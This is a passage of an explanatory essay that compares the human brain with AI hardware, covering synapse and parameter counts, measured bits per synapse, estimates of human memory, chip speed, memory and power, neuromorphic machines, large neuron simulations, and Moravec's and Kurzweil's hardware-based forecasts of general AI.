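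But a model can use one parameter in many places. A convolutional image classifier uses the same few parameters to detect edges at every position in a picture, and a language model applies the same parameters to every token of a text. The brain has no obvious way to do this. Byrnes describes the primary visual cortex as hundreds of thousands of small columns, each of which handles a tiny part of the field of view. If they all detect edges, each has to learn to do so separately, with its own synapses. He admits that he has no comparably tidy explanation for most of the rest of the cortex, and the visual cortex is only 18 per cent of the whole cortex.

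Byrnes's more general reason is that synapses also compute. A chip can fetch a parameter from memory and use it in any calculation, whereas a synapse acts only on the signals that pass through it. If one fact about the world matters to a thousand different calculations, the brain might need a thousand synapses to represent it. Some synapses may also be innate, and serve as a scaffold for learning instead of storing anything learned. He thinks this reduces the relevant count by less than a factor of two. Others may be spares. The commenter AI_WAIFU suggested to him that brains have far more connections than their knowledge requires, partly because neurons are noisy and sometimes die.

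A synapse can also hold information that a parameter does not. Engineers normally decide which units of a model connect before training starts, but the brain grows and removes synapses throughout life, so a synapse's location can also store information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives the upper limit on this information as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible targets. If an axon could form a new synapse on any of 1,000 cells, its choice could carry up to 10 bits, which is more than anyone has measured in a synapse's strength.

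### How many strengths a synapse can have

The usual figure for how much information a synapse's strength can store is 4.7 bits, which comes from rats. Many synapses sit on spines, small protrusions from a dendrite, and a stronger synapse has a larger spine head. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) therefore used head volume as a measure of strength. They worked mainly from a block of tissue from the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories of facts and events. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 287 complete spines, and they reconstructed it from electron microscope images of thin slices.

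To find out how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength, the researchers needed synapses that ought to be equally strong. An axon occasionally makes two synapses on the same dendrite, and these share a history because they receive the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell. The researchers found 17 such pairs in three rats. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two head volumes was only 8.3 per cent of their mean. Random pairs would match this closely only about once in 5,000 attempts. When one axon reached two different dendrites, the heads were no more alike than random ones.

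The largest heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then calculated how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range:

number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log (1 + 2 × 0.083 × z) ≈ 26

Here z sets how far apart neighbouring sizes must be. At the chosen value of about 1, an ideal observer could tell whether a head was above or below a given size 69 per cent of the time. This gives 26 sizes, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. Scientists had expected one or two bits, according to Neuroscience News.

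Some of the same researchers revised the figure slightly downwards in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They reanalysed the block of tissue by sorting the spine heads into bins, each as wide as the typical difference within a pair, and found 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. If synapses used all 24 equally often, each would hold 4.59 bits. The heads were spread somewhat unevenly across the sizes, which reduces this to 4.1 bits. The older method tended to overcount because it included sizes within the range that no spine had. It was also sensitive to extremes. Adding one unusually large head from an earlier data set would have raised the old count from 26 to 39, but the new count only from 24 to 25.

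At 4.1 to 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 51 to 59 terabytes, and 10¹⁵ could hold ten times as much. These estimates assume that a tiny piece of rat hippocampus is typical of the whole human brain. However, Samavat and colleagues say the number of distinguishable synapse strengths differs between brain regions and changes with experience.

Even if the measurement applies everywhere, the brain may be unable to use all the differences in strength that a microscope can detect. Synapses often fail to release any chemical when a spike arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that releases it one time in ten needs about 1,300 spikes to average out these random failures to the observed precision, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. They suggest that slow chemical processes in the spine do this averaging when they set its size. But a single spike cannot reveal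 the resulting strength, whereas a chip reads a parameter exactly every time.

The amount of information a whole network can store and retrieve may therefore be very different from the total for its individual synapses. Theorists have not agreed on how to calculate that amount. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) reports that no framework existed for measuring the information held in a network's connections, and proposes one for a simple type of memory network.

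A parameter may hold about as much information as a synapse. Most models use 16 or 32 bits for each parameter, but many of those bits are unnecessary. Byrnes guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3 to 100 gigabytes with little loss of performance. That is about 4.6 bits per parameter, almost the same as Bartol's figure for a synapse. If Byrnes is right, Mistral Large 4 falls about as far short of the brain in bits as it does in connections.

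### How much people remember

Some researchers have measured what people can remember rather than starting from synapses. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates about 10⁹ bits for a normal adult, or 125 megabytes, which is about one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Von Neumann's much larger early figure of 10²⁰ bits was an estimate of all the impulses the brain conducts in a lifetime, whether or not they leave any memory.

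Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes one of Landauer's methods for estimating how much people remember. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to measure how many answers a person could guess. Landauer converted the difference in scores into bits and divided by the time spent memorising. The result was close to two bits per second for every type of material, which adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits over a lifetime.

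Landauer obtained similar totals in other ways. One method assumed that the brain stores each picture as a random code. The shorter the codes, the more often a new picture would match an old code by chance and seem familiar, so he could estimate their length from how often people made that mistake. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that he found 10 to 14 bits per picture, and that two later studies got results within that range.

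Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how many bits one kind of knowledge requires, an adult's command of English. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms and described each meaning by its position along 300 dimensions, with one bit per dimension, which comes to 12 million bits. Grammar and the sounds and frequencies of words add only about half a million more. Their estimates for the whole language ranged from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, and even the highest is only about 4 per cent of Landauer's total.

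These methods miss anything the tests do not cover. Merkle points out, for example, that Landauer did not measure how many bits a person stores when learning to ride a bicycle. Merkle considers the total accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Byrnes got a larger figure by comparing the brain with a language model. He thinks that at least 10 per cent of the cortex mainly stores information that a language model also contains, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. He guesses that GPT-3, compressed to 100 gigabytes, still contains a hundred times as much of this information as any person knows. On those assumptions, a tenth of the cortex stores about one gigabyte and the whole cortex about 10 gigabytes, or roughly one bit for every thousand synapses. As a check, he calculated that a person would have to store 100 bits every second for 25 years to accumulate 10 gigabytes,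 a rate he thought was, if anything, too high.

Other research also makes that rate look high. Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. Someone speaking at a comfortable 160 words per minute conveys about 13 bits per second. The estimate draws on nearly a century of research, in which most results fell between 5 and 20 bits per second, according to Scientific American. A person who permanently stored 10 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate only one gigabyte. However, 10 bits per second is the rate at which people use information for a task, and they might also learn things from what they see and hear that this rate doesn't include.

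In June 2024 Byrnes raised his estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of people with exceptional memories. One of them, Kim Peek, had supposedly memorised 9,000 or 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculated that this much English would take up about 3 gigabytes if Peek's brain compressed it well, and more if not. Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress.

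If the story is even roughly true, Peek remembered more than twenty times Landauer's total for a normal adult, presumably without having twenty times as many synapses. So how much an ordinary person remembers is a poor guide to how much a brain could hold.

### Storage capacity and useful information

Byrnes said that he had also been careless about the difference between storage capacity and useful stored information. A model with 100 billion random parameters that is trained on a single token has an enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. The 59 terabytes from counting synapses is an estimate of the brain's capacity, while Landauer and Byrnes were trying to measure the information stored there.

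Unused capacity may still be useful. Byrnes came to think that a learning system might need room to track a vast number of possible explanations, nearly all of them false, in case evidence slowly builds up for one of them. This would fit what AI developers find, which is that training a large model and then compressing it often gives better results than training a small one from the start. In 1986, Landauer speculated that people can recall facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than its memories require.

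Jacob Cannell, who has written about the hardware needs of brain-like AI, objected to Byrnes's low figure for another reason. As Byrnes understood him, compressing memory saves space but increases the computation needed to use it, so a system that stored the brain's knowledge in 10 gigabytes might need far more than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that Byrnes allows. Cannell argues that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics processors instead of one because of memory, not speed.

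A commenter on Byrnes's essay gave an example of this trade-off. A program can store a three-dimensional scene compactly in a small neural network, but it then has to use all the network's parameters to work out what is at any one point. If it stores the scene in a large indexed table instead, it can look up the point almost immediately. The visual cortex may be more like the table, because its many separate edge detectors take up space but all work at once.

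Byrnes replied that if the brain used extra synapses to save computation, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3 for similar work, but he estimated that it needs more. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, the tenth whose work overlaps with GPT-3's would perform 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for one thought. He estimated that running GPT-3 on one token and learning from the result takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much.

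This reply is weaker than it looks. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 10¹² FLOP for GPT-3, which reduces its advantage to a factor of three. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s are uncertain by far more than that, and nobody knows whether one token is equivalent to one thought. Byrnes kept his conclusion but became a little less confident after hearing from Cannell. He still says one of the likelier ways he could be wrong is that synapses are the right thing to count, in which case a human-level AI might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

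### Whether a model needs 10¹⁴ parameters

The hundredfold gap between Mistral Large 4 and the brain is evidence that the model has far fewer adjustable connections, but not that it holds less knowledge than a person. If Byrnes's guess is right, GPT-3 already held a hundred times as much factual and linguistic knowledge as any individual, with one parameter for every 570 synapses. A model with a hundred times as many parameters as Mistral Large 4 would not necessarily have a person's abilities, because the count leaves out how the connections are arranged and how learning changes them.

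The gap might matter more for learning. In 2023 Byrnes thought that people's main advantage over AI was their ability to work out how to do something new to them, which he attributed mostly to how the brain learns. AI_WAIFU and the commenter who described the three-dimensional scene thought that the brain's surplus of connections also lets it learn from less data. The commenter estimated that the brain's language areas learn from perhaps a hundredth as much text and speech as GPT-3 did. Brains and language models differ in both how they learn and how many connections they have, so nobody has separated the two explanations.

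The memory that a network of small devices would need differs by a factor of thousands between these views. Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes would fit on one home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and his revised 100 gigabytes would need seven. Storing 4.7 bits for every synapse would take about 3,700 such computers, and each would have to exchange results with the others as the system ran.

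## How do present machines compare with the brain in speed, memory and power?

A graphics card sold for games can now perform almost 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, the rate that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough to match a brain. But the same card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of what it would take to store one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses.

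### From a microcontroller to the largest data centre

The last three columns below divide each machine's speed by the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range, so a value of 1 means the machine matches the brain's speed at that estimate. Most of the speeds are peak rates for 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses are precise enough to imitate a synapse. The supercomputer's speed is a measured rate at 64 bits, and the data centre's is an estimate.

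| Machine | Operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | ÷ 10¹³ | ÷ 10¹⁵ | ÷ 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (STM32N6) | 6 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 MB | about 16 GB/s | 0.2 W | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.000006 |
| Phone (Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5) | 10¹⁴ | up to 24 GB | 85 GB/s | a few watts | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Consumer graphics card (RTX 5090) | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 575 W | 84 | 0.84 | 0.008 |
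| Data-centre chip (Rubin) | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | about 2,500 W | 1,750 | 17.5 | 0.18 |
| Supercomputer (El Capitan) | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ (64-bit) | 5.7 PB | about 240 PB/s | 30 MW | 180,000 | 1,800 | 18 |
| AI data centre (Colossus 2) | about 2 × 10²¹ | about 130 PB | about 4,000 PB/s | 946 MW | 200 million | 2 million | 20,000 |

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, of the kind that runs appliances and sensors. STMicroelectronics' *Achieve new performance levels in industrial and consumer applications with STM32N6* lists 600 billion operations per second for the AI accelerator in the STM32N6 microcontroller. STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6* lists 3 trillion operations per second per watt, which implies that the accelerator alone uses 0.2 watts. The bandwidth figure assumes that the accelerator's two 64-bit connections to memory run at the accelerator's speed of a billion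 cycles per second.

The phone chip appeared at the end of 2025. Beebom reports that its AI processor performs up to 100 trillion operations per second but doesn't state the precision, which is usually 8 bits or fewer for such figures. The bandwidth is from Notebookcheck's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5*. The phone's graphics processor is much slower, at about 3.7 trillion FLOP/s according to Siliconcat. A program that cannot use the AI processor can therefore reach less than half of the lowest estimate of the brain's speed.

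NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 graphics card at 838 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s, or half that if the card adds up the results at higher precision. NVIDIA does not list the power use of Rubin, its newest data-centre chip, but puts 40,000 of the chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts each, including a share of the cooling, networking and other equipment.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ranked first on the November 2025 Top500 list of supercomputers. Its memory and bandwidth in the table are totals for about 44,500 processors. Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, ranked first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published in September. Its speed and memory in the table are what 946 megawatts could support if the whole site used B300 chips, a slightly older design than Rubin. Each B300 needs 1.9 kilowatts,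 including its share of other equipment, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, so the site could power about 500,000. The real site may have a different mix of chips.

Whether a phone or a single chip matches the brain's arithmetic speed depends on the estimate used for the brain. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough, a good phone is ten times as fast as the brain, but if the brain needs 10¹⁷, the newest data-centre chip is less than a fifth as fast. The supercomputer and the data centre exceed every estimate in Carlsmith's range.

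Precision also makes a large difference. NVIDIA advertises 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for Rubin, but only with 4-bit numbers and when the chip can skip many zeros. Without skipping, the figure is 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits and 3.3 × 10¹³ at 64 bits. The chip's speed therefore ranges from fifty times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain to a thirtieth of it.

Brains and chips also reach their totals in different ways. A neuron can fire at most about a thousand times per second, and the fastest axons carry a spike at about 100 metres per second. A chip runs through a billion or more cycles per second, and its signals travel at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once. A method of recognising faces that needed a thousand steps in sequence would be too slow for the brain, because at several milliseconds per step it would take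 several seconds. A chip can run long sequences quickly, so some methods that evolution could never have tried may suit computers.

### A hundred terabytes of synapses

Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each takes 100 terabytes. A byte is 8 bits, somewhat more than the 4.1 to 4.7 bits per synapse that researchers have measured in rats, but it is a convenient size for computers. The H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that the industry still uses as a unit of computing capacity, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing all the synapses takes 1,250 H100s.

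One H100 is fast enough to meet Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, since NVIDIA lists a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits for this generation of chips. The other 1,249 chips are needed only for their memory. Together, the 1,250 chips could perform 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at peak, or 2,500 times the middle estimate.

Newer chips have more memory, but their speed has grown faster than their memory. Rubin has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, 5.7 times the bandwidth and almost 9 times the 8-bit speed. From Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, its successor, speed rose 3.5-fold while memory stayed at 288 gigabytes. Storing the brain's synapses would take 348 Rubins, 3,125 RTX 5090s or about 24 million of the microcontrollers.

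But if Byrnes is right that 100 gigabytes would hold what a brain knows, one Rubin has nearly three times the memory needed.

### The von Neumann bottleneck

Nearly all computers still separate memory from arithmetic, following a design that von Neumann described in 1945. One memory holds the program and the data, and both have to pass through the connection between the memory and the processor. The computer scientist John Backus named this connection the von Neumann bottleneck in his 1977 Turing Award lecture.

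One way to see how tight the bottleneck is for each machine is to divide its memory by its bandwidth, which gives the time it takes to read everything it holds once:

- RTX 5090: 32 GB ÷ 1,792 GB/s ≈ 18 milliseconds
- H100: 80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 24 milliseconds
- Phone with 24 GB: 24 GB ÷ 84.8 GB/s ≈ 283 milliseconds

Suppose the brain's synapses are split among 1,250 H100s, and the program reads every synapse once per millisecond of simulated time. Each step then takes at least 24 milliseconds, so the simulation runs at least 24 times slower than a brain. Each chip could perform about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but the program may need only one or two.

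The microcontroller does better on this measure than any of the larger chips. Its 4.2 megabytes of memory are on the same chip as its arithmetic units, and at 16 gigabytes per second it could read all of that memory in about a quarter of a millisecond. STMicroelectronics describes the accelerator's design as a move away from von Neumann's, because data stream through a chain of arithmetic units without returning to memory after every step. But memory on the processor chip takes up far more area per bit than memory on a separate chip, so there is very little of it.

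Moving data also uses more energy than calculating with it. In figures the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published for an older generation of chips, multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching data from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600. Newer memory is more efficient, partly because manufacturers stack it beside the processor, but fetching still uses most of the energy when the processor uses each number only once.

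Cannell estimates how much energy a program that imitates a brain would use to move data. He assumes about 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic weights, stored some 3 centimetres from the processor. Moving all of them to the processor once takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it a hundred times per second takes 300 kilowatts. In the brain, the weights stay in place and only the neurons' outputs travel. Cannell counts about ten thousand synapses per neuron, so the brain has about ten thousand times fewer values to move.

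### Why brain-like activity suits these chips badly

The chips in the table reach their highest speeds only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers, called matrices. Each row of the grid might contain the weights of one artificial neuron's connections. The chip loads a block of the grid, multiplies every entry by the matching input and adds up the results. It can then use the same block for another set of inputs without loading it again.

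Such a grid would be almost empty for a brain, because each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the 86 billion others. Cannell estimates that even among neurons that are close together, at least nine in ten possible connections are missing in the cortex, and more in the cerebellum. A grid that covered these neighbourhoods would have 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zeros. If the program went through it a hundred times per second, it would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second.

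Spikes reach synapses only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times per second in the whole brain, so 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of those multiplications would involve a missing connection or a silent neuron and accomplish nothing. Cannell can therefore accept Byrnes's estimate of the number of spikes and still think that an ordinary graphics processor would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to imitate them.

Some chips are designed to run faster when many of the weights are zero. NVIDIA lists both a dense and a sparse speed for many of its chips, and the sparse speed is up to twice the dense one. To reach it, a program has to arrange the weights so that two in every group of four are zero. This helps with a pruned language model but does little for a grid in which nine out of ten entries are zero.

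A programmer can also process only the spikes instead of the whole grid. Whenever a neuron fires, the program looks up its synapses and adds each weight to the right receiving cell. This takes very few operations, but the receiving cells are scattered across memory, and memory chips deliver data in blocks. If the program has to fetch 32 bytes to get the one it needs, then 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second require 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second. The 1,250 H100s have a combined bandwidth of 4.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second, so they could just about keep up, with their arithmetic units almost idle. Storing each neuron's outgoing weights next to each other in memory would reduce the traffic, but the chips would also have to send a message for every spike that crosses from one to another.

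Byrnes doubts that any of this matters for artificial intelligence. He expects engineers to do the cortex's job without imitating its neurons, and their programs could use full grids. Language models are at least a partial example, since they produce fluent text with dense multiplication. Cannell replies that the cortex's language areas do much the same computation as a language model, but in a larger and sparser form that takes less energy. He cites studies in which a model's internal activity predicts brain activity in people reading or listening. Byrnes does not think such correlations show that the two work the same way. A network that learned similar features by a different method would pass many of the same tests.

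### Twenty watts against a thousand megawatts

At 20 watts per brain, the RTX 5090 uses as much power as 29 brains, El Capitan as much as 1.5 million and Colossus 2 as much as 47 million. These machines also do much more arithmetic than one brain does, and the power comparisons that people often quote to show how far computers have to go don't account for that.

A better comparison divides speed by power. Rubin's 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 8 bits, for 2,500 watts, comes to 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt. The brain's figure depends on how fast it is:

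| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP/s per watt, brain | More efficient | Power Rubin needs for one brain's worth | Electricity per hour at 10 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | Rubin, by 14 times | 1.4 W | 0.014 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain, by 7 times | 143 W | 1.4 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | Brain, by 700 times | 14 kW | $1.40 |

On the lowest estimate, the brain is no longer more energy-efficient than the chip. This table overstates the chip's efficiency, though, because it assumes that the chip always runs at its peak rate. A program that spends most of its time waiting for memory does much less arithmetic with the same power.

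The memory requirement makes the comparison much worse for computers if only one artificial brain is running. The 348 Rubins needed to hold 100 terabytes use 870 kilowatts, more than 40,000 times as much as a brain. But they can do enough arithmetic for about 6,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Cannell points out that such a cluster can run many copies of one brain-sized network, because each weight it fetches can serve all the copies. The power per copy then falls towards the 143 watts in the table. This only works while the copies share their weights. If each copy learned different things from its own experience, as people do, the cluster would have to store what each had learned separately and fetch those weights for that copy alone.

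Byrnes thinks the brain's greater energy efficiency has no practical importance. In a reply to Cannell, he imagined a chip that uses a thousand times as much energy as a brain for the same calculations. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than his local minimum wage, so electricity would be a minor expense if the system could do a skilled person's work.

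His argument is sound for a thousandfold disadvantage, but not for every case above. A single artificial brain that had 348 Rubins to itself would use $87 of electricity per hour, more than most people earn. Electricity is also the smaller part of the bill. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs the largest cloud companies $2.26 per hour, while its 1.9 kilowatts of electricity cost 19 cents at Byrnes's price. A B300 has 268 gigabytes of usable memory, so holding 100 terabytes takes 374 of them and costs about $845 per hour. The cost per copy is trivial if thousands of copies can share the chips, but otherwise it is higher than many lawyers' fees.

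The brain's lead in energy efficiency shrinks by a factor of a hundred or more if we count energy from the original sunlight, as some defenders of computers do. Solar panels convert about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity, while crops store perhaps a hundredth of it, and people then lose more in farming, processing and digestion. This seems a fair way to count the energy needed to feed a worker, but the change mostly reflects how inefficiently plants store sunlight and is little evidence of how well brains compute.

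Energy may also explain why the brain is so slow. Cannell calculates that a machine with as many synapses as the brain and the same energy efficiency would use about 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second. At a million cycles per second, it would use 10 kilowatts and have to shed that heat from something the size of a head. With a fixed supply of energy, a memory can be large and slow or small and fast. On his account, the brain evolved a large, slow memory, while the makers of graphics processors chose a small, fast one.

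### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic hardware is an attempt to build chips modeled on the brain. Each chip contains many small cores, and each core stores the synaptic weights of its neurons in its own memory. The artificial neurons exchange short messages in place of spikes. The circuits use little power when their neurons are inactive.

Intel announced one of the largest such machines, Hala Point, in April 2024 and installed it at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. It is about the size of a microwave oven and has 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Zhejiang University in China followed in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips.

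| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 110 | up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 W |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 W |

Intel compared Hala Point's number of neurons to an owl's brain, and Zhejiang University compared Darwin Monkey's to a macaque's. The machines fall much further short of an animal's brain in number of synapses. Hala Point would have to be about 780 times larger to have 10¹⁴ synapses, and would then use 2 megawatts at maximum power. The 348 Rubins that could store the same number use less than half of that. Neuromorphic chips, like the microcontroller, keep memory beside the arithmetic. Memory of that kind is bulky, so a machine needs a great many chips to have enough of it.

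Intel says, however, that Hala Point can run all 1.15 billion of its neurons at 20 times the speed of biological ones, and a fair comparison of energy use should account for this. It can also run conventional neural networks at more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. That is about twice Rubin's figure, although Rubin's includes a share of the data centre's power. Intel measured Hala Point's figure on a network with about nine tenths of its connections removed, using random noise as the input, so it reflects the hardware's efficiency with sparse activity, not its performance on a useful task. Intel calls the machine a research prototype and did not design it to model real brains.

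Darwin Monkey's builders report that they have used it to run a version of a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for reasoning, writing and mathematics, and to make early simulations of the brains of a roundworm, a zebrafish, a mouse and a macaque. The language model's abilities came from training on conventional hardware, so they are better evidence of what DeepSeek's software can do than of what the machine's two billion neurons can do.

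SpiNNaker2, developed at the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, simulates neurons in software, which gives it flexibility that fixed circuits lack. Each chip has 152 simple processors of the type found in phones and appliances. A SpiNNaker2 system at Sandia has about 175,000 processors and can simulate 150 to 180 million neurons, or roughly a thousand per processor. The number depends on how complicated the programmer makes each neuron.

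The main obstacle for all these machines is software. Training a conventional network depends on calculating how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error. A spike either happens or does not, so a slight change usually has no effect but occasionally has a large one. Researchers have found ways around this, but the most capable AI models still come from methods that suit graphics processors, and a company that wants to run those models has little reason to buy other hardware.

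### Simulating billions of neurons on supercomputers

Large simulations of spiking neurons have mostly run on ordinary supercomputers. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons and about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses on Sequoia, the machine that Grace later compared with the brain. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time and used all of Sequoia, which drew about 8 megawatts. IBM used simplified neurons from a neuromorphic chip it was designing, and said it had not built a realistic simulation of a human brain.

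In 2013 researchers in Japan and Germany used the K computer, a 13-megawatt machine in Kobe, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The researchers connected the neurons at random because they wanted to test the software and the computer's memory.

Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, simulated 68 billion neurons, about as many as in the human cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. Unlike the two earlier simulations, this one had a task, which was to simulate the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. The cerebellum helps to adjust this reflex. The model produced patterns of activity like those recorded in animals, but it ran 578 times slower than real time.

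Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai later simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, using brain scans to set the strength of the connections between regions. They found that communication between processors and access to memory limited the simulation more than arithmetic did, which is what one would expect from the calculations for the H100.

Other teams have used their computing power to model neurons in more detail. In November 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. It had only about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but each neuron had a realistic branching shape and its own electrical currents. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds on Fugaku, which uses about 30 megawatts, while a mouse's entire brain uses a small fraction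 of a watt.

None of these simulations could hold a conversation or plan a journey. IBM's network had the most neurons, six times as many as a person, but it was not designed to perform any task. Neuron count is a poor guide to ability in animals too. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours. A brain's abilities depend on where its neurons are, how they connect and what they have learned, and the builders of a machine with two billion neurons have to supply all of that themselves.

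## Does brain-level hardware tell us when general intelligence will arrive?

Long before ordinary computers came close to the brain's speed, people used estimates of that speed to predict when general AI would arrive. Most of these forecasts follow the same steps:

1. The brain performs X operations per second.
2. Computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, so machines of speed X will be affordable by year Y.
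3. Once people can afford such machines, the software will soon follow, so general AI will arrive near year Y.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the forecast surprisingly little. If the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every year, the ten-thousandfold gap between the ends of Carlsmith's range moves the date when $1,000 buys brain-level hardware by only 13 years. The assumption about how soon the software will follow is much riskier, because nobody can work that out from the price of chips.

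### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he became interested in the question in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's computer was far too slow to interpret stereo images in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed existing computers were fast enough and the field needed new ideas, which he joked would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought the field needed much faster machines. Intel had recently put a whole computer on one chip, and in 1974 he suggested that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million such chips.

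His later forecasts relied on the falling price of a single computer. The last row of the table comes from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

| Date of forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine that would match it | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors | About 1984 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
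| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 home computer | Before 2030 |

Moravec cited past progress in AI as evidence that abilities would follow hardware. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions per second because budgets per machine shrank as fast as prices fell. After 1990 their speed doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cars long distances. He also cited Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he rated at a thirtieth of the brain's speed. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no independent measure of that share.

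Moravec's hardware forecast has done well. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the RTX 4090, a gaming card already on sale in January 2023. That is close to Moravec's 10¹⁴, about seven years ahead of his deadline, although a computer with this card costs more than $1,000, and the card reaches that speed only on highly parallel arithmetic. Memory has not kept up with speed. Moravec observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and he thought the brain had the same ratio. The newer RTX 5090 has one byte for every 26,000 operations per second.

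Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec expected. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By 2040, he predicted, a robot would have a human's intellectual capabilities. In 2010 people could buy small robot vacuum cleaners, which he had correctly expected to come first, but no robot that could also do the other chores. His 2040 prediction can't be tested yet. Moravec also said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skill once their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. Housework may be such a skill, but if the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 100 terabytes of memory, robots' computers haven't matched it yet.

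The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument with a higher figure for the brain. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020, when it reached 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. According to a list of his predictions in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025. He also expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it could not tell it from a person.

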